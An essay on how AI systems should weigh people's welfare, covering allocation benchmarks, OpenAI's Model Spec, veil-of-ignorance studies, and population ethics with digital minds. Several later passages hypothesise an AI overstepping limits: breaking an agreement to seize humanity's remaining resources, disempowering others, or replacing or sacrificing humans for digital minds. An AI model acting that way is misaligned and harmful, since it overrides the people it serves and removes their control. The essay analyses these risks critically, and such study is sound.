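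Researchers sometimes cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues use it to limit the options to weighted sums. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to defend the sum as a training target, but notes that its utilities concern guaranteed outcomes, not gambles. In Harsanyi's proof, people's preferences over gambles determine how much each person's gain counts. Raters who compare two finished answers don't reveal what risks they would take to get the better one, so the theorem doesn't show that adding up their rewards is right.

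Pooling people's preferences sometimes neglects a group that is worse off. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* reports three studies, in the US and the UK, of attitudes to using AI in the welfare system. People who claimed benefits were more averse to it than people who didn't, whatever the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Claimants also estimated non-claimants' preferences more accurately than non-claimants estimated theirs. A system trained on pooled ratings would therefore tend to follow non-claimants, who are least affected by it, and asking them to imagine a claimant's point of view would not fully correct this. The case for giving claimants extra weight is strong here, but it depends on facts about their lives that a reward model doesn't contain.

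### Models that divide resources

A trained model may also have to allocate things directly. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models as allocators of work. In each of 63 cases, a model handed out 50 questions, one at a time, to twelve smaller language models of unequal ability. If a recipient failed, the allocator could pass the question to another. After each round, the allocator received the return so far (correct answers divided by their cost) and the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient had received. Its score was the return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient.

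| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of those with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

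All 20 models distributed tasks less equally than random assignment would have, and Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly towards utilitarianism. Limiting the models' output length strengthened this tendency, while threats or temptations in the prompt made allocations fairer but less productive.

The word "utilitarian" doesn't fit well here. Shi and colleagues treat the tasks a recipient gets as its welfare, so total welfare is just the number of assignments, but the models favored output. A total utilitarian would even have a slight reason to favor the least capable recipients, because a question they fail can go to someone else, which adds an assignment. The score has a similar problem. Average income times one minus the Gini coefficient is the equally distributed equivalent income under Gini weights, but this score multiplies output by the equality of tasks, which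 are different quantities.

Not all the differences between models reflect different values. GPT-5-High scored lower than DeepSeek-V3-0324 on both equality and productivity, so a trade-off between the two would not explain its choices. Two one-line strategies beat every model, which suggests that many of the models were bad at the task.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four models with people who had answered the same ten problems in an earlier study. The paper illustrates the options with a case in which one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25.

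| Ann gets | Bob gets | Values | What is special about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | First | (35, 35) | No inequality |
| First | Second and third | (45, 65) | Highest minimum |
| First and third | Second | (80, 40) | Highest total |
| First | Second | (45, 40) | Neither prefers the other's share |

People often chose the option with the least inequality. The models rarely did, unless it was also *envy-free*, meaning that nobody prefers anyone else's share. They used maximin only when envy-freeness didn't decide between the options. When the prompt did not ask for fairness, they tended to maximize the total. Only GPT-4o used money well to even out an unequal division of goods.

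However, when the models could pick an allocation from a list instead of working one out themselves, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equal one. So part of the gap between models and people came from the difficulty of finding an equal division. It is also unclear whether the models should copy people here, because in the case of Ann and Bob, the equal division leaves one good unused and makes both worse off than the maximin option.

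Those four models are now old, and newer ones differ from people in other ways. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.6-Terra to judge shares of treasure as one of four pirates, and compared their answers with those of 150 people. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with the matching person 61% of the time, less than the much smaller Phi-4-14B, at 67%. The models applied a stricter standard of fairness to the shares than people did, yet they almost never accepted a swap that would help another pirate at their own expense. The study tested how models judge their own share, so it doesn't show whether current models still favor output when they allocate for others.

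In medicine, recent models seem to follow a different principle, procedural fairness. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models could judge patients' moral responsibility about as well as people do, but refused to use those judgments when allocating scarce medical resources. They held to procedural fairness more firmly when they reasoned for longer. Models thus favor output in one setting, envy-freeness in another and equal procedures in a third, which is hard to reconcile with any single rule for adding up or comparing welfare.

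### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers could try to fix this by writing a rule into their models' instructions. OpenAI takes another approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It said models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise, the company argued, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

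In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency and acting with care. None of these is a rule for trading one person's welfare against another's. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A total utilitarian and a supporter of leximin could both accept these requirements and still disagree about whether many small harms outweigh one large one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them philosophically similar.

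Under this approach, a hospital could presumably tell a model to prioritize the sickest patients or to save as many years of life as possible, and the model should follow either instruction within OpenAI's safety boundaries. That is reasonable while people disagree about the right rule, but it leaves the choice to whoever writes the instructions. When the instructions don't cover a case, the result depends on tendencies the model picked up in training.

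### Choosing a principle without knowing who benefits

One proposal is to choose principles for AI systems behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that people behind the veil might want AI to follow egalitarian or prioritarian principles. In a strong version of this view, an AI system would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values.

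Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four, where some positions were much more productive than others. An AI assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or maximize the total harvest by helping the advantaged ones. Some participants chose between these principles without knowing their own position, and others knew it.

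| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The odds ratio shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing the principle of helping the disadvantaged. If half of the informed participants had chosen that principle, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did.

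The veil's effect also persisted after the game. In study 2, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now lose by it, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. In study 1, attitudes to risk explained about 6.5% of the variation in what people chose behind the veil, while whether they mentioned fairness explained 51%. This partly answers the worry that people behind a veil are only insuring themselves, though participants who mentioned fairness after choosing may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

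*How can we build human values into AI?*, an article for DeepMind by two of the researchers (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), says that the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game. However, the research paper reports no significant effect in study 5, which removed the phrase "most disadvantaged" from the description of one principle. The wording may therefore have contributed to the effect in the other studies, although study 5 was small and may have missed a real effect.

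The researchers told PsyPost (2023) that they would like the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in more regions and cultures. A version with more principles would also help, because participants had only two options. They could not choose to maximize the harvest while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and a vote for helping the disadvantaged could come from a supporter of leximin or from someone who wanted to give the disadvantaged only a little extra weight.

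## What the rules would tell a powerful AI about which beings should exist

A chatbot's choices mostly affect people who would exist anyway. An AI system that ran factories and data centers could also affect how many beings exist, if computer programs can have welfare. The weight a rule gives to extra lives would then matter at least as much as the weight it gives to the worst off.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain why digital minds might get far more welfare out of the same resources than humans do. Software is easy to copy, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as a human population would in centuries. The energy that keeps one person alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. Because computer hardware is much faster than neurons, a digital mind could experience thousands of subjective years in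 one calendar year. More speculatively, engineers could design minds with stronger pleasures or wishes that are very easy to satisfy.

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare a *super-beneficiary*. The idea goes back to the "utility monster" that Robert Nozick described in 1974. The monster gains more from any sacrifice than the victims lose, so total utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than ours, but pointed out that enough ordinary lives have the same effect.

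Digital welfare also seems more likely to come from large numbers of minds than from minds with very large capacities. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts. Their median estimates were a 20% chance of computers with subjective experience by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Assuming the first such mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the experts expected digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Most doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much in the first decade. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, and respondents disagreed about whether the minds' lives would be good or bad.

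An AI would also have to decide what counts as one being, because none of the rules defines this. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) distinguishes the number of digital minds from their welfare significance, since some might have strong desires but few conscious experiences. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, thinks that shutting down 999 of 1,000 identical copies is closer to closing browser tabs than to killing 999 people. If each of the 1,000 copies has a welfare level of 10, their total welfare is 10,000 if we count them separately and 10 if we count them as one mind.

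### Replacing humans one at a time

Suppose that all available resources support 100 people at welfare level 100, and one person's share could instead support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much welfare as a person. We replace the people one at a time, each with ten such minds, until no humans are left.

| | 100 humans | 99 humans, 10 minds | 1 human, 990 minds | 1,000 minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
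| Total welfare | 10,000 | 109,900 | 9,900,100 | 10,000,000 |
| Average welfare | 100 | 1,008 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Sum of square roots | 1,000 | 1,990 | 99,010 | 100,000 |
| Total egalitarianism, Gini weights | 10,000 | 19,983 | 9,890,210 | 10,000,000 |

Every row rises at every step, so by transitivity the world without humans ranks highest. A prioritarian discounts the minds' high welfare, but ten very happy lives still add more than one happy life. Even a rule that gives no credit for welfare above the best human level would rank ten lives at that level above one. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks each step as an improvement unless the critical level is above 11,100. A critical level that high exceeds the minds' welfare, so the rule would rank an empty world above all of these.

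Under total utilitarianism, replacing a person with these minds can be better even if the minds probably feel nothing. If there is a 1% chance that they have the stated welfare and a 99% chance that they have none, ten of them have an expected total of 1,000, compared with 100 for the person they replace.

Leximin also ranks the larger population higher. In the first step, truncated leximin compares the 100 humans with the 100 worst off in the larger population, who are 99 humans at 100 and one mind at 10,000. Critical-level leximin adds nine imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller population and gives the same ranking whatever that level is. Absolute priority for the worst off therefore doesn't protect humans here, because the person who never exists isn't counted in the larger population.

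### When living people pay

The argument so far concerns people who would never be born. An AI can't remove a living person from the list, because the list includes everyone who ever lives. Killing someone, or taking the resources they live on, instead lowers their lifetime welfare, say from 100 to 40. Under total utilitarianism, this is still an improvement if it makes room for ten minds with a welfare of 10,000 each, since the gain of 100,000 outweighs the loss of 60.

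Leximin's answer now depends on which version the AI uses and whether the minds exist already. Suppose the other 99 humans stay at 100.

| Change | Truncated leximin | Critical-level leximin, c = 0 | Critical-level leximin, c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human never exists, and ten minds do | Better | Better | Better |
| A living human falls to 40, and ten minds come to exist | Worse | Better | Worse |
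| A living human falls to −5, and ten minds come to exist | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| A living human falls to 40, and ten existing minds gain | Worse | Worse | Worse |

In the second row, critical-level leximin with c at 0 compares the human at 40 with an imaginary person at 0, and so approves the sacrifice. Someone who chose leximin to protect living people would probably be dismayed that it lets an AI ruin their lives as long as they stay above neutrality and the AI creates enough new minds. To avoid this, she needs truncated leximin or a higher critical level.

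Even then, humans get priority only while they are worst off. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds quickly and run newer ones on the same hardware. If this produced billions of minds with very short lives at level 0.01, leximin would require taking resources from humans at 100 whenever this helped those minds at all, until humans were nearly as badly off. Counting animals could have the same result.

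Another way to protect living people is to deny that we have any reason to create happy beings. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". A strict version of this view gives an AI no reason to create super-beneficiaries, and a reason not to if existing humans would suffer. But it also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. And it no longer protects living people once the new minds exist, because those minds then have claims like anyone else's. An existing mind could, for example, benefit from extra hardware that let it run faster and gain many more subjective years.

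### Inequality between humans and digital minds

Egalitarians who use Gini weights have no better reason to object, even though a world in which some beings are at 100 and others at 10,000 is extremely unequal. The last row of the replacement table already includes that inequality, and it still rises at every step because the growing share of very happy minds outweighs the gaps between them and the remaining humans.

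A stronger penalty can change this. Suppose an egalitarian subtracts 2% of the sum of the welfare gaps between all pairs from total welfare. The original 100 humans have a value of 10,000. Replacing one of them creates 990 pairs with a gap of 9,900 each, and the value falls to about −86,000. It keeps falling until about a quarter of the humans have been replaced, then rises, and passes its original level when half have been replaced. With no humans left, there is no inequality and the value is 10 million.

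So this egalitarian would oppose the first replacement and welcome the last one. An AI following her rule would have a reason to keep the two kinds of being from living in the same world. If they already did, it could remove the inequality by letting the smaller or less happy group die out. The penalty is also too strong to be plausible. After the first replacement, raising each of the ten minds' welfare by 1 without harming anyone would add 10 to total welfare but 19.8 to the penalty, so the rule violates Pareto.

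### Priority for groups

*Group prioritarianism* tries to save humanity by giving priority to badly off groups instead of badly off individuals. Its motivation is that many people would rather save the last polar bears than build a shopping mall in their habitat, even if the mall produced more welfare. The rule adds up welfare within each group and then applies a function g that rises more and more slowly:

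g(total welfare of humans) + g(total welfare of digital minds)

Suppose that humans get x% of all resources, digital minds get the other y%, and the digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient. If g is the square root, the AI maximizes √x + √(1,000y). At the best division, moving a little from one group to the other barely changes this sum, so y must be 1,000 times x, and humans get about 0.1%. If g is the logarithm, the efficiency factor only adds a constant, since ln(1,000y) = ln(1,000) + ln(y), so each group gets half.

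The square root therefore protects humanity as a group but saves very few individual people. If the resources could support eight billion people, humans would keep enough for about eight million. In the example with 100 humans, their share would support a tenth of a person, and replacing the last human would still count as an improvement.

The logarithm gives humanity more, but the result depends entirely on the number of groups. It divides resources equally among them, so if the AI also counted 998 animal species, humanity's share would fall from a half to a thousandth. If every individual is a separate group, the rule is ordinary prioritarianism, which supports full replacement. The rule ranks populations by total welfare if humans and minds form one group.

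Creating new groups can also raise the score. If a group's value is the square root of its total welfare, one group with a total welfare of 1,000 has a value of about 31.6. If its members start oppressing the bald people among them, and this splits it into two groups with total welfare of 500 and 499, the combined value rises to about 44.7. We can block this by not comparing populations that contain different groups. But then the rule doesn't count creating the oppressed group as making things worse, and the AI can't use the rule to answer our original question of whether a world with only humans is better than one that humans share with digital minds.

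The rule also makes an individual's claim depend on their group's history. Whether a chocolate bar should go to an Egyptian or to someone just as well off from another country could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Supporters may welcome this when a group was oppressed in the past, because it gives a reason for reparations even after the two groups are equally well off.

### Giving up impartiality

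Hendrycks thinks it is a mistake to judge from an impartial point of view. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital utility monster. He thinks an agent or community should multiply each being's welfare by how closely the being is connected to that agent or community, then add up the results. Connection means carrying part of the agent's or community's distinctive pattern of memories, relationships and values. If many beings carry the same part of the pattern, the connection it provides is divided among them. A hundred trillion barely happy AIs with no shared history would therefore add little from a human community's point of view.

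Giving more weight to beings with closer social ties gives up anonymity. Two communities could rank the same pair of populations in opposite ways, and a powerful AI with close ties to a few owners would have a reason to favor them over everyone else. Closeness also doesn't clearly favor humans, since, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, we may have stronger social ties to digital assistants and advisers than to people on the other side of the globe. They also warn that similar arguments for favoring one's own kind have long been used to justify oppression.

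### A compromise that costs each side little

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that doesn't require settling these disputes. They compare three policies:

- A: humans get all resources.
- B: super-beneficiaries get all resources.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They think C may also be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds could make the world astronomically rich. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times all the wealth we have now. So both sides should be willing to give up some chance of their favorite policy to make C more likely.

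C does less well under leximin. If it leaves the worst-off living human even slightly below the level that A would provide, truncated leximin ranks A higher, however much the digital minds gain. A total utilitarian AI that had agreed to C would still prefer B, and its rule would require it to take the last 0.01% once it no longer needed human cooperation. Shulman and Bostrom see keeping the arrangement stable as the greater challenge, and suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. They acknowledge that it may be wrong to engineer someone's preferences to secure their consent.

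Sharing would also require changes to existing institutions. If every being got the same basic income, rapid copying could push it below what a human needs to survive. If payments instead went wherever they did the most good, they would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human. Shulman and Bostrom ask what limits we would accept if humans could copy themselves as easily. We might require parents to post a bond for each child's support, or make copies share one vote. Then it would not obviously be discrimination to apply the same limits to digital minds.

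### How much one ideal future is worth under another rule

A future that is ideal under one rule may be nearly worthless under another. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, lists population ethics among several ways the future could lose most of its possible value without anybody noticing. The earlier problem of dividing 1,600 units of a resource shows how this can happen, because the best population is different under each of total, critical-level and average utilitarianism. The table shows the value of each of these populations as a share of the best possible result under each rule.

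| Judged by | 400 people at 1 | 100 people at 3 | One person at 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 100% | 75% | 10% |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, c = 1 | 0% | 100% | 19% |
| Average utilitarianism | 3% | 8% | 100% |

With a critical level of 2, the population that total utilitarianism ranks best would have a value of −400, which is worse than an empty world. A future with vast numbers of happy but short-lived digital minds could be like this. In this example, 100 people at 3 is the safest choice for someone unsure whether the total or the critical-level rule is right, but it does badly by the average rule.

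If people own digital minds as property, the minds may be much worse off than they could have been. But if digital minds get full voting rights, they may soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. Some egalitarians would also regard lasting inequality between humans and digital minds as a catastrophe.

A future can lose most possible value even if everyone in it has a wonderful life. Forethought defines value using gambles, so a future has less than half the value of the best one if a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction would be better. By a total utilitarian standard, a future with a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time would fall far short of the best one, because they would use so few of the universe's resources. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the standard,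 since it favors giving up that future for an even chance of the best future or extinction.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) describes how such calculations treat persons as interchangeable containers of value. A total utilitarian thinks human extinction would be terrible mainly because of the happy lives it would prevent, which by some estimates include 10⁵⁸ digital people. Torres, with some qualifications, holds instead that extinction would be bad only to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short, so it need not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children.

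Rawls's objection about the separateness of persons applies to treating persons as containers. The objection is strongest when an AI sacrifices living people to create new ones, and weaker when the replacement is peaceful. On Torres's own view, there is nothing bad about humanity's disappearance if nobody suffers or dies early, though an AI also has no reason to bring it about.

Torres also points out that people who agree on preventing human extinction may mean different things by "human extinction". Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By that definition, an AI could replace every member of our species without causing human extinction. An instruction to "preserve humanity" would therefore be dangerously vague.

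### Whether an AI should have a complete ranking

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a single complete objective. Arrhenius's theorems show that any complete ranking of populations, including one learned from human feedback, violates some strong moral intuition. One could decide which intuition to give up, but Eckersley thinks building that decision into an AI would be irresponsible while people disagree so much. He proposes that the AI leave some comparisons open.

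He proves that it must leave at least two open. We can see why from the four conditions in the simplest of Arrhenius's theorems, if we assume that these populations are large enough for the conditions to apply:

- A: ten people at 100
- B: ten people at 101 and 1,000 at 1
- C: 1,010 people at 2
- D: 1,010 people at 3

Dominance Addition makes B at least as good as A, Inequality Aversion makes C at least as good as B, Egalitarian Dominance makes D better than C, and Quality makes A at least as good as D. Suppose the AI accepts the first three comparisons and leaves only the last open. By transitivity, those three make D better than A, so the AI is rejecting Quality, not staying undecided about it. The same happens if it leaves any other single comparison open, because the remaining three always contradict it.

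An AI that suspends judgment about both Quality and Dominance Addition avoids the contradiction. It can rank D above C and C at least as high as B, while leaving A unranked against all three.

Eckersley has a similar result for an AI that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%. At least one condition therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. With n conditions in the circle, the 25% becomes 1/n.

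The proofs are correct, but they support leaving comparisons open less strongly than Eckersley suggests. Dominance Addition implies that B is at least as good as A, and an AI that can't compare them doesn't accept this. So a complete ranking has to reject only one condition, while a partial ranking fails to affirm at least two. Someone who finds all four conditions obviously true therefore gets no more of them from a partial ranking. A partial ranking is more attractive to someone who is unsure which condition to give up.

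Leaving comparisons open can also lead an AI to make things worse. Suppose it may choose either of two options when it can't compare them. If it can't compare D with A, or A with B, it could move from D to A and then to B, even though it ranks B below D. To avoid this, it would have to remember the options it has given up. Eckersley recognizes that the largest difficulty is knowing how to act when a comparison is open. The AI could ask for supervision, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do nothing, but none of these is ideal. If other systems are already copying digital minds, doing nothing also affects who will exist.

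He conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents uncertain of their objectives will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The replacement argument gives a reason to doubt the second conjecture. Total, average, prioritarian and leximin rules all imply that it is better to create happier minds in place of future humans, so an AI that was unsure which of these rules was right would still be sure about that choice. Most of these rules would also give it a use for more resources. Uncertainty protects humans only if the AI takes seriously at least one view that values them differently.

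### Acting without knowing the right rule

An open comparison can at least record what people think. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that people forced to choose between options they can't compare may seem irrational to an AI, because they may choose differently when asked again. Letting them say that they can't compare the options avoids this misunderstanding. An AI could then treat a comparison between 100 humans and 1,000 digital minds as unresolved instead of inferring a preference from a forced answer.

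The AI could also weigh several rules by how likely each is to be right. But this requires a common scale for their values, and the choice of scale can reverse the result. Forethought gives an example with three equally likely utilitarian views. The first sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be. The AI must choose between two options. The cautious option has a 90% chance of a pleasant future around one star, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

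If extinction has a value of 0 and the best future a value of 1 on all three views, the worst future in this example has a value of −10,000 on the third view. The average value is then about 0.5 for the cautious option and −333 for the bold one. But the AI could instead compare the views by assuming that the worst future is equally bad on the two views with no limit on how bad a future can be. The first view's values are then 10,000 times as large, and the averages become about 167 for the cautious option and 1,667 for the bold one. The bold option now has the higher average, although the AI's uncertainty about ethics hasn't changed.

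Leximin can't be included in such an average, because no formula gives every population a value that matches leximin's ranking. The method also doesn't necessarily protect minority views. Shulman and Bostrom note that, depending on how one handles the uncertainty, it can favor spending everything on super-beneficiaries even if one thinks this is probably not the best use of resources. They find it more plausible to set some resources aside for existing humans.

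A simpler approach is to limit what the AI may do, whatever its ranking. It might, for example, have to leave living people's resources alone and get permission before creating minds that could have welfare. Such limits would block the sacrifices in the second table even if a total utilitarian or critical-level leximin ranking favored them. Delaying the creation of digital minds could prevent an enormous amount of welfare if their lives would be as good as the replacement argument assumes. But the case for caution is strong because people can lift a limit later, while replacing humanity would be hard to undo. It is especially strong while nobody knows which programs have welfare or how to count them.

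Even if an AI must get permission before it creates new beings, somebody has to decide when to grant it. If only humans vote, they may vote to create a class of cheap servants. If digital minds vote as well, whoever makes the most copies may win. In both cases, the beings who might be created can't vote on whether they should be.

Bargaining could work better than voting in some cases. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get the other galaxies within reach, about 20 billion of them, so each side gets nearly everything it wants. Such deals are harder between total utilitarians and others who also want as many resources as possible but would use them differently. Bargaining also gives most influence to those who already have power. And it invites threats, since someone who doesn't care about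 digital suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless those who do care hand over their share. On views that give suffering extra weight, even a few such threats, if carried out, could outweigh most of the good the agreement was meant to secure.
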